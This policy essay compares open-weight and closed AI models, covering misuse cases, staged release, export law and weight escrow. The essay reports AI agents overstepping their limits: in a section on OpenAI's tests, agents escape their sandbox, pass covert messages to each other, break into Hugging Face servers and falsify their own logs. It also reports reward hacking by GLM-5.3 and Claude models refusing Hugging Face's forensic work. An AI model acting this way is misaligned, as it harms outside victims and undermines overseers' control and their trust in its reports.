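Closed developers can describe misuse in much more detail. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the state-sponsored campaign against roughly thirty organisations later that year. It could also see that Claude had sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

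These attacks are at least as serious as any publicly documented attacks that used open-weight language models. They show that a closed model's safeguards can fail for long enough that attackers harm many victims, although Anthropic could eventually ban the accounts.

Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, lists two other cases from 2026 without identifying the AI model used in either. In May, Google stopped an attack that used a previously unknown software flaw, and believed the attacker had used AI to write the code. In July, the security company Sysdig reported what it judged to be the first ransomware attack carried out by an AI agent from start to finish. During the attack, the agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds without human help.

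### Why private misuse leaves few traces

The developer of a closed model has a record of every request a criminal makes, but a criminal who runs downloaded weights may leave no record outside their own machine. Investigators can study the malicious software afterwards, but code written by Qwen may look much like code written by Claude or a person. The LameHug malware was unusual because it contacted its model through an online service, which left evidence that running the model privately would not have.

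Suppose that criminals carry out 50 attacks with closed models and 50 with privately run open ones. Closed developers detect and report 30 per cent of theirs, while investigators identify the model in 2 per cent of the private cases. On average, the public then learns of 15 closed-model attacks and one open-model attack. Closed models would look 15 times as dangerous, although criminals had misused both equally. There would also be a 36 per cent chance that no open-model attack was recorded. A short list of open-weight cases is therefore weak evidence that open weights are safe.

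The bias is smaller for very large disasters. If AI helped criminals shut down hundreds of hospitals, everyone would notice, even if nobody could tell which model they had used. The public record is therefore better evidence about the total harm than about how much of it comes from open weights.

The people who write these reports also have reasons to be selective. Security companies sell protection and get more attention when they announce an attack as the first of its kind. Reporting misuse of Claude may make Anthropic look careful, but the company also has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of its rivals' models. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Irregular, which does not sell a competing model, also found weak safeguards. GLM-5.3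 refused none of the company's 13 attack scenarios, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). An attacker could evidently use the model, but neither test shows that anyone has.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to use privately run models for semi-autonomous attacks, much like those Anthropic documented on Claude. If he is right, attacks could become more common while detailed reports of them become rarer, because attackers would be leaving the services that can monitor them.

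None of these cases involves an attempt to make a biological weapon with open weights. So we can't yet tell from the public record whether determined attackers would also get the small benefit that novices got in the laboratory trial, or whether Bostrom was right about cheap ways to kill millions.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to write code that exploits a software flaw. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the models as agents, meaning copies that can use tools and work by themselves. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet.

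The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Many agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They could fetch software from an internal store, and they learned to leave each other messages there. They then found a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which also hosts test data. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat.

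OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June to 7 July | Took control of the internal software store | OpenAI investigated an alert but let the test continue, then took the store offline on 5 July and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 to 10 July | Reached the internet and found 14 Hugging Face users' login details in a public dataset | OpenAI did not notice |
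| 11 to 13 July | Ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied private data and code | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and announced it on 16 July |
| 19 to 21 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI noticed, traced the Hugging Face attack to its models and announced this |
| 23 to 29 July | None reported | OpenAI shut down the research model's family and locked up its weights |

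OpenAI thinks the agents wanted the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make a false solution look genuine. Some agents also learned to falsify parts of their own activity logs. The investigators found small-scale falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the logs they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators.

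Their investigation was independent but limited. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it, and read over a thousand complete logs. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their account, but they write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Investigating the attack with GLM-5.2

Hugging Face had to work out what the attacking agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The Claude models it tried first refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands, so it ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and the attackers' data inside the company.

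This is the clearest recorded case of open weights working as a fallback. Hugging Face's accounts were still open, but it couldn't use the closed models for its most urgent task. It also didn't need the best model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2's cyber abilities close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then five months old. That supports Woodward and Rogoyski's view that much defensive work doesn't require frontier models.

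Hugging Face's experience may not apply to everyone. The company specialises in AI models and, unlike most hospitals, already had the computers and staff to run one. Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 only a month earlier, so a similar attack in May would have left Hugging Face with a weaker fallback. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out that the American company's fallback came from China. That dependence could become a problem when Hugging Face next needs a newer model, though it wasn't one during the investigation.

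Developers of closed models could remove part of the problem by giving approved security teams a version with fewer restrictions. But the teams would have to get approval before an attack, and their confidential logs would still go to the developer. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises defenders to have a capable local model tested and ready before they need it.

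A capable model won't help defenders much if the flaws it finds aren't patched. By 22 May, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws Mythos Preview had found, but only 75 flaws had been patched, according to Aspen Digital. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The theory that software favours defenders assumes they can patch quickly, and these maintainers couldn't, even though defenders had the better model first.

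### Whether OpenAI lost control of its models

OpenAI temporarily lost control of its agents, which clearly acted against its intentions. It could stop them once it noticed, but it did not stop the test until twelve days after they first gained access to the internet on 8 July. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week, and OpenAI could not undo the theft of private data.

Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, but it let OpenAI shut down every copy of the research model afterwards, which would have been impossible with a published model. OpenAI found one version still running on 29 July, six days after it had reported the rest shut down. As the theory predicts, being able to recall the model helped only once OpenAI had discovered the problem.

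After the incident, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, the earliest in April. It could find them months later because it had kept records of the tests. A small firm testing an open-weight model might never check for such cases, so accidents with open models are probably also missing from the public record.

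Ordinary customers of closed models face a smaller risk than these tests suggest. OpenAI found in later experiments that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make its models over a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside their task. People who run downloaded weights have to build such protections themselves. These protections would be useful for GLM-5.3, which has also cheated in tests. Irregular told it not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used that code to reach the right answers. It did not break into any systems in the tests Pogorelec describes. The cause may still be similar, since both OpenAI and Irregular describe the cheating as "reward hacking", which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended.

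### GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training

GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about its own training, which is a different kind of warning sign. Højmark and Newman, of Apollo Research, came across this in records of routine tests that did not mention training or future models. For example, the model reasoned that if training rewarded a bad action, that action could become more likely in future.

Højmark and Newman report none of the further steps that would have to occur before such reasoning led to a loss of control. GLM-5.3 would have to have a goal that its developer did not want, hide that goal well enough to keep it through training, and act on it after release. Its users would also have to be unable to stop it.

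This reasoning also occurs in models without open weights. OpenAI describes it in one of its unreleased models, which sometimes considered what training might reward and in some cases went ahead anyway. Publishing GLM-5.3's weights did not cause its reasoning, but did make the model easier for outsiders to examine.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from GLM-5.3's attempts to work out what would earn a reward during training. To test this, researchers would need records from different stages of training, which developers do not release with the finished weights.

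## Staged release: testers and defenders first, everyone later

When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers and defenders get them on the same day. In a staged release, the developer opens access in steps, for example to testers and defenders first and to everyone later. This gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer stop if a test goes badly. But people who want the weights as a fallback have to wait, and the developer may never release them to everyone.

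### OpenAI's trial with GPT-2

The first prominent staged release was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write news articles that many readers found believable, which raised fears of automated spam and propaganda. OpenAI published the smallest version first and the others over the next nine months:

| Month in 2019 | Weights in the version released |
|---|---|
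| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI used the pauses between releases to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. Outside researchers helped, including a team at Cornell University that asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version.

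Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate in practice.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know every threat, and it had no way to monitor people who ran downloaded copies. It also expected misuse to become more likely once models wrote more reliably and coherently, so the trial is weak evidence of how staged release would work for a more dangerous model.

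The delay also depended on nobody else publishing an equivalent model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two master's students at Brown University, who had never built a language model, published their own version of the largest GPT-2 model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training it at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. They argued that language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders.

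OpenAI therefore kept little from anyone by waiting the last two months or so. It finished the planned stages anyway, to give other developers a complete example. A few had already staged their own releases, including the Allen Institute for AI with its model Grover. The institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

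### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic staged access by user instead of by model size. In April 2026, Project Glasswing began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company, including Anthropic, yet had strong enough safeguards for a public release of such a model.

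About 50 partners had joined by May. The launch partners Anthropic lists, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, are all based in the United States. Anthropic chose the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that outside testers would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

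The public release of Fable 5 in June widened access, but still only through an online service that a government order could interrupt. Anthropic has not promised to publish the weights of any of these models. Project Glasswing may make a foreign hospital's software safer, but it doesn't give the hospital a fallback if it loses access to AI.

### Testing between announcement and publication

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. That left eleven days for outside testing. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of the model's hacking skills on 23 July, four days before the deadline.

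The institutes found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. CAISI noted that four closed models had already completed the same simulated attack, so this ability was no longer rare. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to some of their tests, and they reported no tests of a version that an attacker had retrained. They also set no pass mark, so no result would have obliged Moonshot to stop the release. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as promised (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

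Z.AI went further with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and held back the weights for two weeks (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and listed 2,436 that its models had found.

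Before its partners had finished testing, Z.AI announced that the delay would last two weeks. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview also takes two weeks to patch on average. The delay gave the partners time to look for major problems with the model, but hardly enough time for everyone else to prepare for it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

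### Tying each stage to a test

If a release date is fixed, users know when to expect the model, but the date has to be set before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. Several proposals therefore make each step of the release depend on test results.

*Beyond the Binary*, written by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in July 2025 and issued as a paper in February 2026, gives the leading role to governments' AI safety institutes. The institutes would work with experts in fields such as biology to set thresholds and testing methods, which developers would apply before publishing a model. Models below the thresholds could be fully open. For models above them, developers could let approved researchers download the model, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share patient data, or let people use it in a closed environment without receiving the weights. The paper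 accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

Any laboratory approved to download the weights can leak them. Meta limited the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them publicly about a week later.

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 leaves more of the decision to the developer. Before release, the developer retrains its own model to find the most harmful version an attacker could make. It then places the model in one of three zones:

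- Green means that the remaining risk is acceptable even if people modify the model. The developer publishes the weights.
- Yellow means that the risk is tolerable only with precautions. The developer restricts access or opens it in stages.
- Red means that the model has crossed one of the framework's red lines. The developer suspends or postpones the release until it has evaluated the model again.

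A model's zone depends on where people would use it, who might misuse it, what it could help them do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add safeguards later. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only options left are measures outside the model, such as better defences or limits on download sites.

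*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Inkling's developer Thinking Machines, describes a similar staged release. Defenders first use a model through a service and then fine-tune it there. Vetted safety researchers examine the weights, and the public gets monitored access before any full release. The company could still close accounts at every stage before it publishes the weights.

| Proposal or test | Who tests | Threshold | If the model fails |
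|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Binary* | Developers, using safety institutes' methods | Institutes would set it | Approved users only, or no release |
| Tse and colleagues | Developer, with outside audits for the most capable models | "Red lines" and a judgement of overall risk | Staged release or suspension |
| Thinking Machines | Developer and four outside organisations, for Inkling | Significant added risk beyond existing open models | No fixed rule yet |
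| Kimi K3 | British and American institutes | None | Nothing |

Neither *Beyond the Binary* nor the framework gives a single number that separates acceptable models from dangerous ones. The framework calls for a "holistic judgment" by developers, which lets them consider much more than a test score but also makes it easier for those who want to publish a model to find reasons to do so.

### Using the delay to prepare

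In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), policy researcher Helen Toner argues that delays are useful even though they cannot last. The best model costs more to train each year, but matching any given level of ability soon becomes much cheaper. To keep a certain hacking skill from criminals forever, a government would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including ordinary laptops.

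Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". In that time, defenders know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a model or by predicting dangerous abilities earlier. Better prediction also avoids a drawback of delay that Toner doesn't discuss, which is that people who lose access to other AI would have only older open models to fall back on.

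She warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and that someone might find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also does not expect this approach to work against AI systems that escape human control.

Software companies can fix many flaws in a few months. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in its Firefox browser, which took over 100 developers about two months. Businesses using another Anthropic model to check their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

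Volunteers who maintain open-source software have far less time. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 that had been patched, or about one in eight. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, but most of those findings had not yet reached a maintainer, so this ratio makes the volunteers look slower than they are. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the public count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The total number of repairs is therefore higher than either count, but nobody outside the partners can say by how much.

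The programmer known as pancake maintains radare2, a program for analysing software, as a hobby. In October he asked Anthropic to scan it, and about two weeks later he received 372 reports and found no false alarms among them. If each took an hour to check and fix, he would need more than nine full working weeks. According to VulnCheck, another project, curl, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, so some maintainers also spend time on reports that lead to no repair.

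By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to update. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this secrecy now protects users less, because AI agents can turn small public clues into a working attack. A delay of four or five months gives a well-staffed company time for one round of finding, patching and updating, but it is too short for a hobby project or a hospital with rarely updated machines.

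In biology, a few months would be enough to buy masks or require DNA suppliers to screen orders, at least if the funding and laws were already in place. Vaccines take longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised in the West about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast, and the developers knew which virus they were fighting. Defenders with early access to an AI model wouldn't know which disease an attacker would choose. Toner suggests broad measures such as antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, disease monitoring, and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. Most of these would take years to build, so governments would have to start well before a dangerous model existed.

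### How long to wait

Suppose a developer is deciding how many months, T, to wait before publishing a model. Each month of waiting avoids $25 million of expected harm, which matches the earlier example of $300 million a year. It also costs people who want a better fallback $10 million, so the net gain from waiting is $15 million a month.

After five months, a rival publishes an equally capable model. Attackers can now use that one, so waiting longer prevents no harm. Most people who wanted a fallback can use it too, but some can't, perhaps because their government forbids models from the rival's country. Suppose waiting still costs this group $3 million a month.

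| Delay (T) | Total gain from waiting |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | About $7 million |
| 2 months | $30 million |
| 5 months | $75 million |
| 8 months | $66 million |
| 12 months | $54 million |

The gain is largest when the developer waits exactly as long as its rivals do. If users lost $30 million a month instead of $10 million, waiting would do more harm than good from the first day. The table leaves out the lasting benefit of fixing flaws during the delay. Including it would favour waiting, but only as long as defenders could keep up with repairs.

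Open models trail the best closed models in hacking skills by four to seven months, which suggests roughly how long it will take a rival's open model to match them. A company whose model is already behind the leaders may have much less time. Z.AI was due to publish GLM-5.3, which was better at hacking than Kimi K3, about a month after Moonshot published Kimi K3. If Moonshot had waited six months to publish, the last five months of the delay would have kept few hacking abilities out of the public's reach.

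Developers could lengthen the useful delay by all agreeing to wait. A developer acting alone could publish as soon as a rival does and wouldn't have to guess the date. But if every developer followed that rule, none would publish first. Defenders would gain time, but people who wanted a fallback would have only older models and wouldn't know when to expect newer ones.

Short delays do those people very little harm. At the pace of progress METR measured, a two-week wait increases the leader's advantage over the fallback by about 9 per cent, judged by the length of tasks each can handle. A five-month wait makes that advantage 2.6 times as large.

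### A promised release can't replace a model during a cutoff

These are the losses if the developer does publish in the end. A government with a 20 per cent yearly chance of a cutoff has about a 9 per cent chance of losing access during a five-month wait. If that happens, the promise of future weights doesn't help, and the government has to rely on whatever weights it has already downloaded.

The release is also least likely to happen when the government most needs it. If Washington has just cut off a country's access to American models, it is unlikely to let an American company publish an equivalent one for that country to download. China's proposed licences for new releases could give Beijing the same power to block them.

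Developers also reserve the right to change their plans. In August 2019 OpenAI warned that a partner's finding, or misuse of the version already published, could change its plan to publish the largest GPT-2. Thinking Machines writes that its stages don't automatically end in published weights. Without that freedom, developers would gain little from testing first, because they would have to publish the weights regardless of the results.

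A binding commitment would therefore need to list the findings that would justify a delay and name someone other than the developer to judge them. The staged release board proposed in 2021 could take on that job, although it was meant only to choose early users. A contract could make the developer pay customers if it cancelled the release for commercial reasons, such as deciding that the model would earn more as a paid service. But no contract could make the developer publish the weights if its own government forbade it, and courts often excuse companies from promises that have become illegal to keep.

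### What US export law says about published weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open model, since foreign users could already get the open one. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies had to comply.

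The general export regulations still apply, but they mostly exclude "published" technology and software, meaning anything that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. Once a developer has put a model's weights online on those terms, a foreign ministry can normally download them without an American licence. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

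Weights that a developer has promised but not yet published don't have this protection. The Commerce Department could send the developer a letter like the one that stopped Fable 5, requiring a licence before any foreigner receives the file. A court might reject that requirement, because publication would take the weights outside the regulations. But the developer would probably comply first and contest the letter afterwards, as Anthropic did in June. If a company announces a release five months ahead so that defenders can prepare, its government also has those five months to stop it.

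## Weights held in escrow for allies

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's government can stop the release. Weight escrow would avoid this risk by having the developer give an encrypted copy of a closed model to a third party before any crisis. The third party would hand the copy to an allied government only after an agreed event, called the trigger. The ally could then run the model on its own machines, watch for misuse and close accounts, as any provider of an online service can.

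If escrow worked, the supplier could not take the model back, but someone could still stop anyone who misused it. Nobody has tried it, and as of early December 2026, no government or leading AI developer appears to have published a contract, or even a detailed proposal, for holding a leading model's weights on behalf of allies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend many ways to prepare for a cutoff, but not escrow. The closest working examples are a store of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan and the escrow contracts that companies use for ordinary software.

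### From software escrow to weight escrow

A company that depends on a supplier's software may worry that the supplier will go bankrupt. The two companies can hire an escrow agent to keep a copy of the source code and release it to the customer if the supplier fails. *What is Software Escrow* (2026), a guide from Escode, which sells this service, puts the cost at £750 to £1,250 to set up and £1,400 to £1,850 a year to maintain.

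Escode also offers "AI escrow", which covers a model's weights, training settings and hardware requirements. It protects a business if a supplier fails, but it doesn't protect a country against a foreign government. Many AI products are software built around a leading developer's model. For these, Escode's list of deposits includes the access key to the underlying model's online service. That key would not have helped a customer whose product ran on Claude Fable 5 on the night of 12 June 2026, because Anthropic had just switched the model off.

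The terms in the middle column below come from Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020). The last column lists the terms a weight escrow would need, which nobody has agreed to yet.

| Step | Software contract | Weight escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Code and instructions within 20 business days | Encrypted weights, the software that runs them and the filters around them |
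| Proof that the copy works | A check for damage and viruses, with fuller tests if someone orders them | A trial run, compared with the developer's live service |
| Updates | A new copy after each release | The same, with a missed deposit counting as a trigger |
| Trigger | Bankruptcy, closure or failure to support the product | Loss of access for more than a set number of days |
| Handover | Up to 20 business days after a claim, if the supplier doesn't object | Hours or days |
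| Permitted uses | Only to continue the service the customer was paying for | The same, with bans on passing the weights on or removing safeguards |

Escrow London warns in its template that its tests do not guarantee a usable deposit. A weight escrow would need stronger proof, because an undamaged file could still contain an older or weaker model than the one the developer sells. An inspector could give the deposited copy and the live service the same few thousand questions and compare the scores. The inspector could then record a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the contents, so that later inspectors could check the file without decrypting it.

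ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, already requires thorough checks from the agents that hold copies of registration records. Under its current rules, a single faulty record makes the whole deposit fail (ICANN, 2024). ICANN (2007) describes how agents decrypted each file to verify its origin and then destroyed the decrypted copy. An escrow agent could check model weights the same way, though each test would give a thief a brief chance to copy them.

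Software escrow contracts release deposits too slowly to help in a cutoff like the one in June. Under Escrow London's template, a customer who has lost support must give the supplier 10 business days to restore it. The supplier then has another 10 to object to the customer's claim, and the agent has 10 more to deliver the deposit. A customer who complained on 12 June might have waited until 24 July, more than three weeks after Fable 5 came back. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the deposit until an arbitrator rules, and the template sets no deadline for the ruling.

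Suppose that a cutoff lasts 60 days and that staff need a week after handover to get the model running. The delay then limits how much of the loss the escrow can prevent:

| Time from cutoff to handover | Days of use | Largest share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 52 | 87% |
| 4 weeks | 25 | 42% |
| 6 weeks | 11 | 18% |

In the earlier insurance example, a fallback had to prevent more than 20 per cent of the loss to justify its cost of $40 million a year. An escrow that cost as much and took six weeks would not be worth having. Faster contracts exist, such as ICANN's, under which agents must generally release their records within 24 hours of receiving a digitally signed notice.

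### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the main ingredient of reactor fuel, for countries that lose their normal supply. Kazakhstan stores it at a plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. The Kazakh foreign ministry described it as a reserve for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank in Kazakhstan receives first shipment, becomes operational*.

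The IAEA's published terms resemble those of an escrow. A country can ask for uranium if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it cannot buy any elsewhere. It must have a full inspection agreement with the agency, no unresolved inspection issues and no record of diverting nuclear material. The agency's director general decides whether the request meets these conditions. The country then pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor.

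The idea came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, which offered $50 million for it in 2006. Laura Holgate, one of its vice-presidents, set out design choices that would matter just as much for AI. The reserve should be outside the main supplier countries. The conditions should be clear in advance, and whoever judges whether they have been met should be insulated from politics. The countries that store or process the fuel should change their export procedures beforehand, so that they could not hold up a delivery.

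Going from that offer to a full reserve took 13 years. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, and the last shipment arrived in December 2019. Donors pledged $150 million to set it up and run it until 2036, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. The first shipment took more than four weeks to arrive from France, and the agency had to negotiate transit agreements with China and Russia. A developer could send weights to an escrow holder in a day, but the political negotiations might take as long as they did for the bank.

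According to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the plant's operator said that no country had requested any fuel from the bank, so it remains untested. We can't tell from this whether the bank's existence discourages suppliers from cutting anyone off or whether nobody has needed it.

The comparison with AI fails in one respect, because model weights, unlike reactor fuel, aren't used up. The bank's 90 tonnes would fill the core of one large reactor or refuel it three times, and the world had about 440 power reactors in 2021. One deposit of weights could serve every ally at once if they had enough computers.

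Fuel also runs out, so a country that draws on the bank must eventually go back to its supplier. A country that receives weights can keep using them after the dispute ends, and inspectors can't weigh or count copies as they can uranium. Holgate suggested charging countries the price in their broken supply contract, so that nobody would invent a dispute to get cheaper fuel. An ally with an escrow agreement would be far more tempted to invent one, because it would get a permanent copy of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The agreement could require the ally to keep paying its usual fees and to delete the weights once access returned, but the developer would have trouble checking that every copy was gone.

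### Splitting the key

A single escrow holder could give in to pressure, sell the weights or let someone steal them. Encrypting the weights reduces this risk if no single holder has the whole key. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 splits the key into n shares. Any t of the shares are enough to rebuild the key, while fewer than t reveal nothing about it.

For t = 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key, but one holder alone can't, because lines through a single point could cross the axis at any height. For t = 3 the computer uses a parabola, which takes three points to fix, and for higher values it uses more complicated curves. Real systems do this with whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock.

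Thieves need t of the n shares to unlock the weights. People who want to block a handover need to withhold n − t + 1 shares, so that fewer than t remain. Raising t therefore makes theft harder and blocking easier.

Suppose there are five holders: the developer, its government, two allies and a neutral body. Suppose also that each has a 5 per cent chance of having its share stolen in a given year.

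| | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that thieves need | 3 | 4 |
| Shares that blockers need | 3 | 2 |
| Can the developer and its government block a handover? | No | Yes |
| Can the allies and the neutral body unlock the weights without them? | Yes | No |
| Yearly chance that thieves get enough shares | 0.12% | 0.003% |

With t = 4, the government could stop the other holders from rebuilding the key by withholding its own share and ordering the developer to withhold its share too, which is the的 situation the escrow is meant to protect against. With t = 2, the two allies could unlock the weights whenever they liked. Only t = 3 prevents both, and it gives the neutral body the deciding vote as long as the allies agree with each other.

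They might not agree. If the supplier's government persuaded one ally to hold back its share, the other ally and the neutral body would have only two of the three shares needed. Adding holders would make a handover harder to block. With seven holders, three of them neutral bodies in different countries, and t = 4, the developer and its government would need to win over two others to block it. Thieves would need four shares, and their yearly chance of getting them would be about 0.02 per cent, lower than with five holders and t = 3.

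These low figures assume that the thefts are independent. If all the holders used the same security software, one flaw in it could expose every share. The figures also depend heavily on how careful each holder is. If each had a 20 per cent chance of having its share stolen each year, thieves would get at least three of the five in about 6 per cent of years.

### What the key does not protect

The key protects only the escrowed file. The developer's working copies stay unlocked in the data centres that serve its customers, and those might be easier to steal. The key also can't show that the developer deposited the right model.

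Once the holders hand over the key, the ally has to unlock the weights to run them, and any administrator with enough access could copy them. Some AI chips can reduce this danger by keeping the weights encrypted outside the chip, unlocking them only inside protected memory, and producing a signed statement of which software is running. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests as a topic for research that such hardware could protect weights from theft and let countries verify one another's promises about how they use a model.

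The signed statement is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip, and American firms design most of the leading chips. If the protection needs regular approval or updates from the chipmaker, a US order to the chipmaker could stop the model from running. Washington would then regain the power that the escrow was meant to remove, through the same hardware that keeps an ally from copying the weights. A chip that never had to contact its maker would avoid this problem, but its security flaws would go unrepaired.

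Either the supplier must trust the ally not to copy the weights, or the ally must trust a foreign chipmaker not to disable them. In both cases, the ally's government decides who is misusing the model. It can ban a criminal gang from its service, but no outsider could easily stop the government from using the model to watch its own citizens.

### Five ways an escrow could fail

If an American company holds the weights in escrow, the Commerce Department could stop the handover with one letter restricting their export. Storing the weights abroad offers only limited protection, because US export rules can still apply to American technology after it leaves the country, and the department can revoke an export licence it has already granted. A Swiss or Japanese holder with customers in the United States might obey an American order to protect the rest of its business.

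Microsoft has made a promise that partly addresses this problem. ITPro's *Microsoft says it’ll protect EU cloud customers from shutdown demands* reports that the company pledged to keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland. If a court forced Microsoft to suspend its services, European partners would have the legal right to use that code. Microsoft also says its commitment to fight such orders in court is legally binding. The pledge covers Microsoft's own software, not the weights of a leading AI model, and an American export order could still forbid the partners to use the code even with Microsoft's permission.

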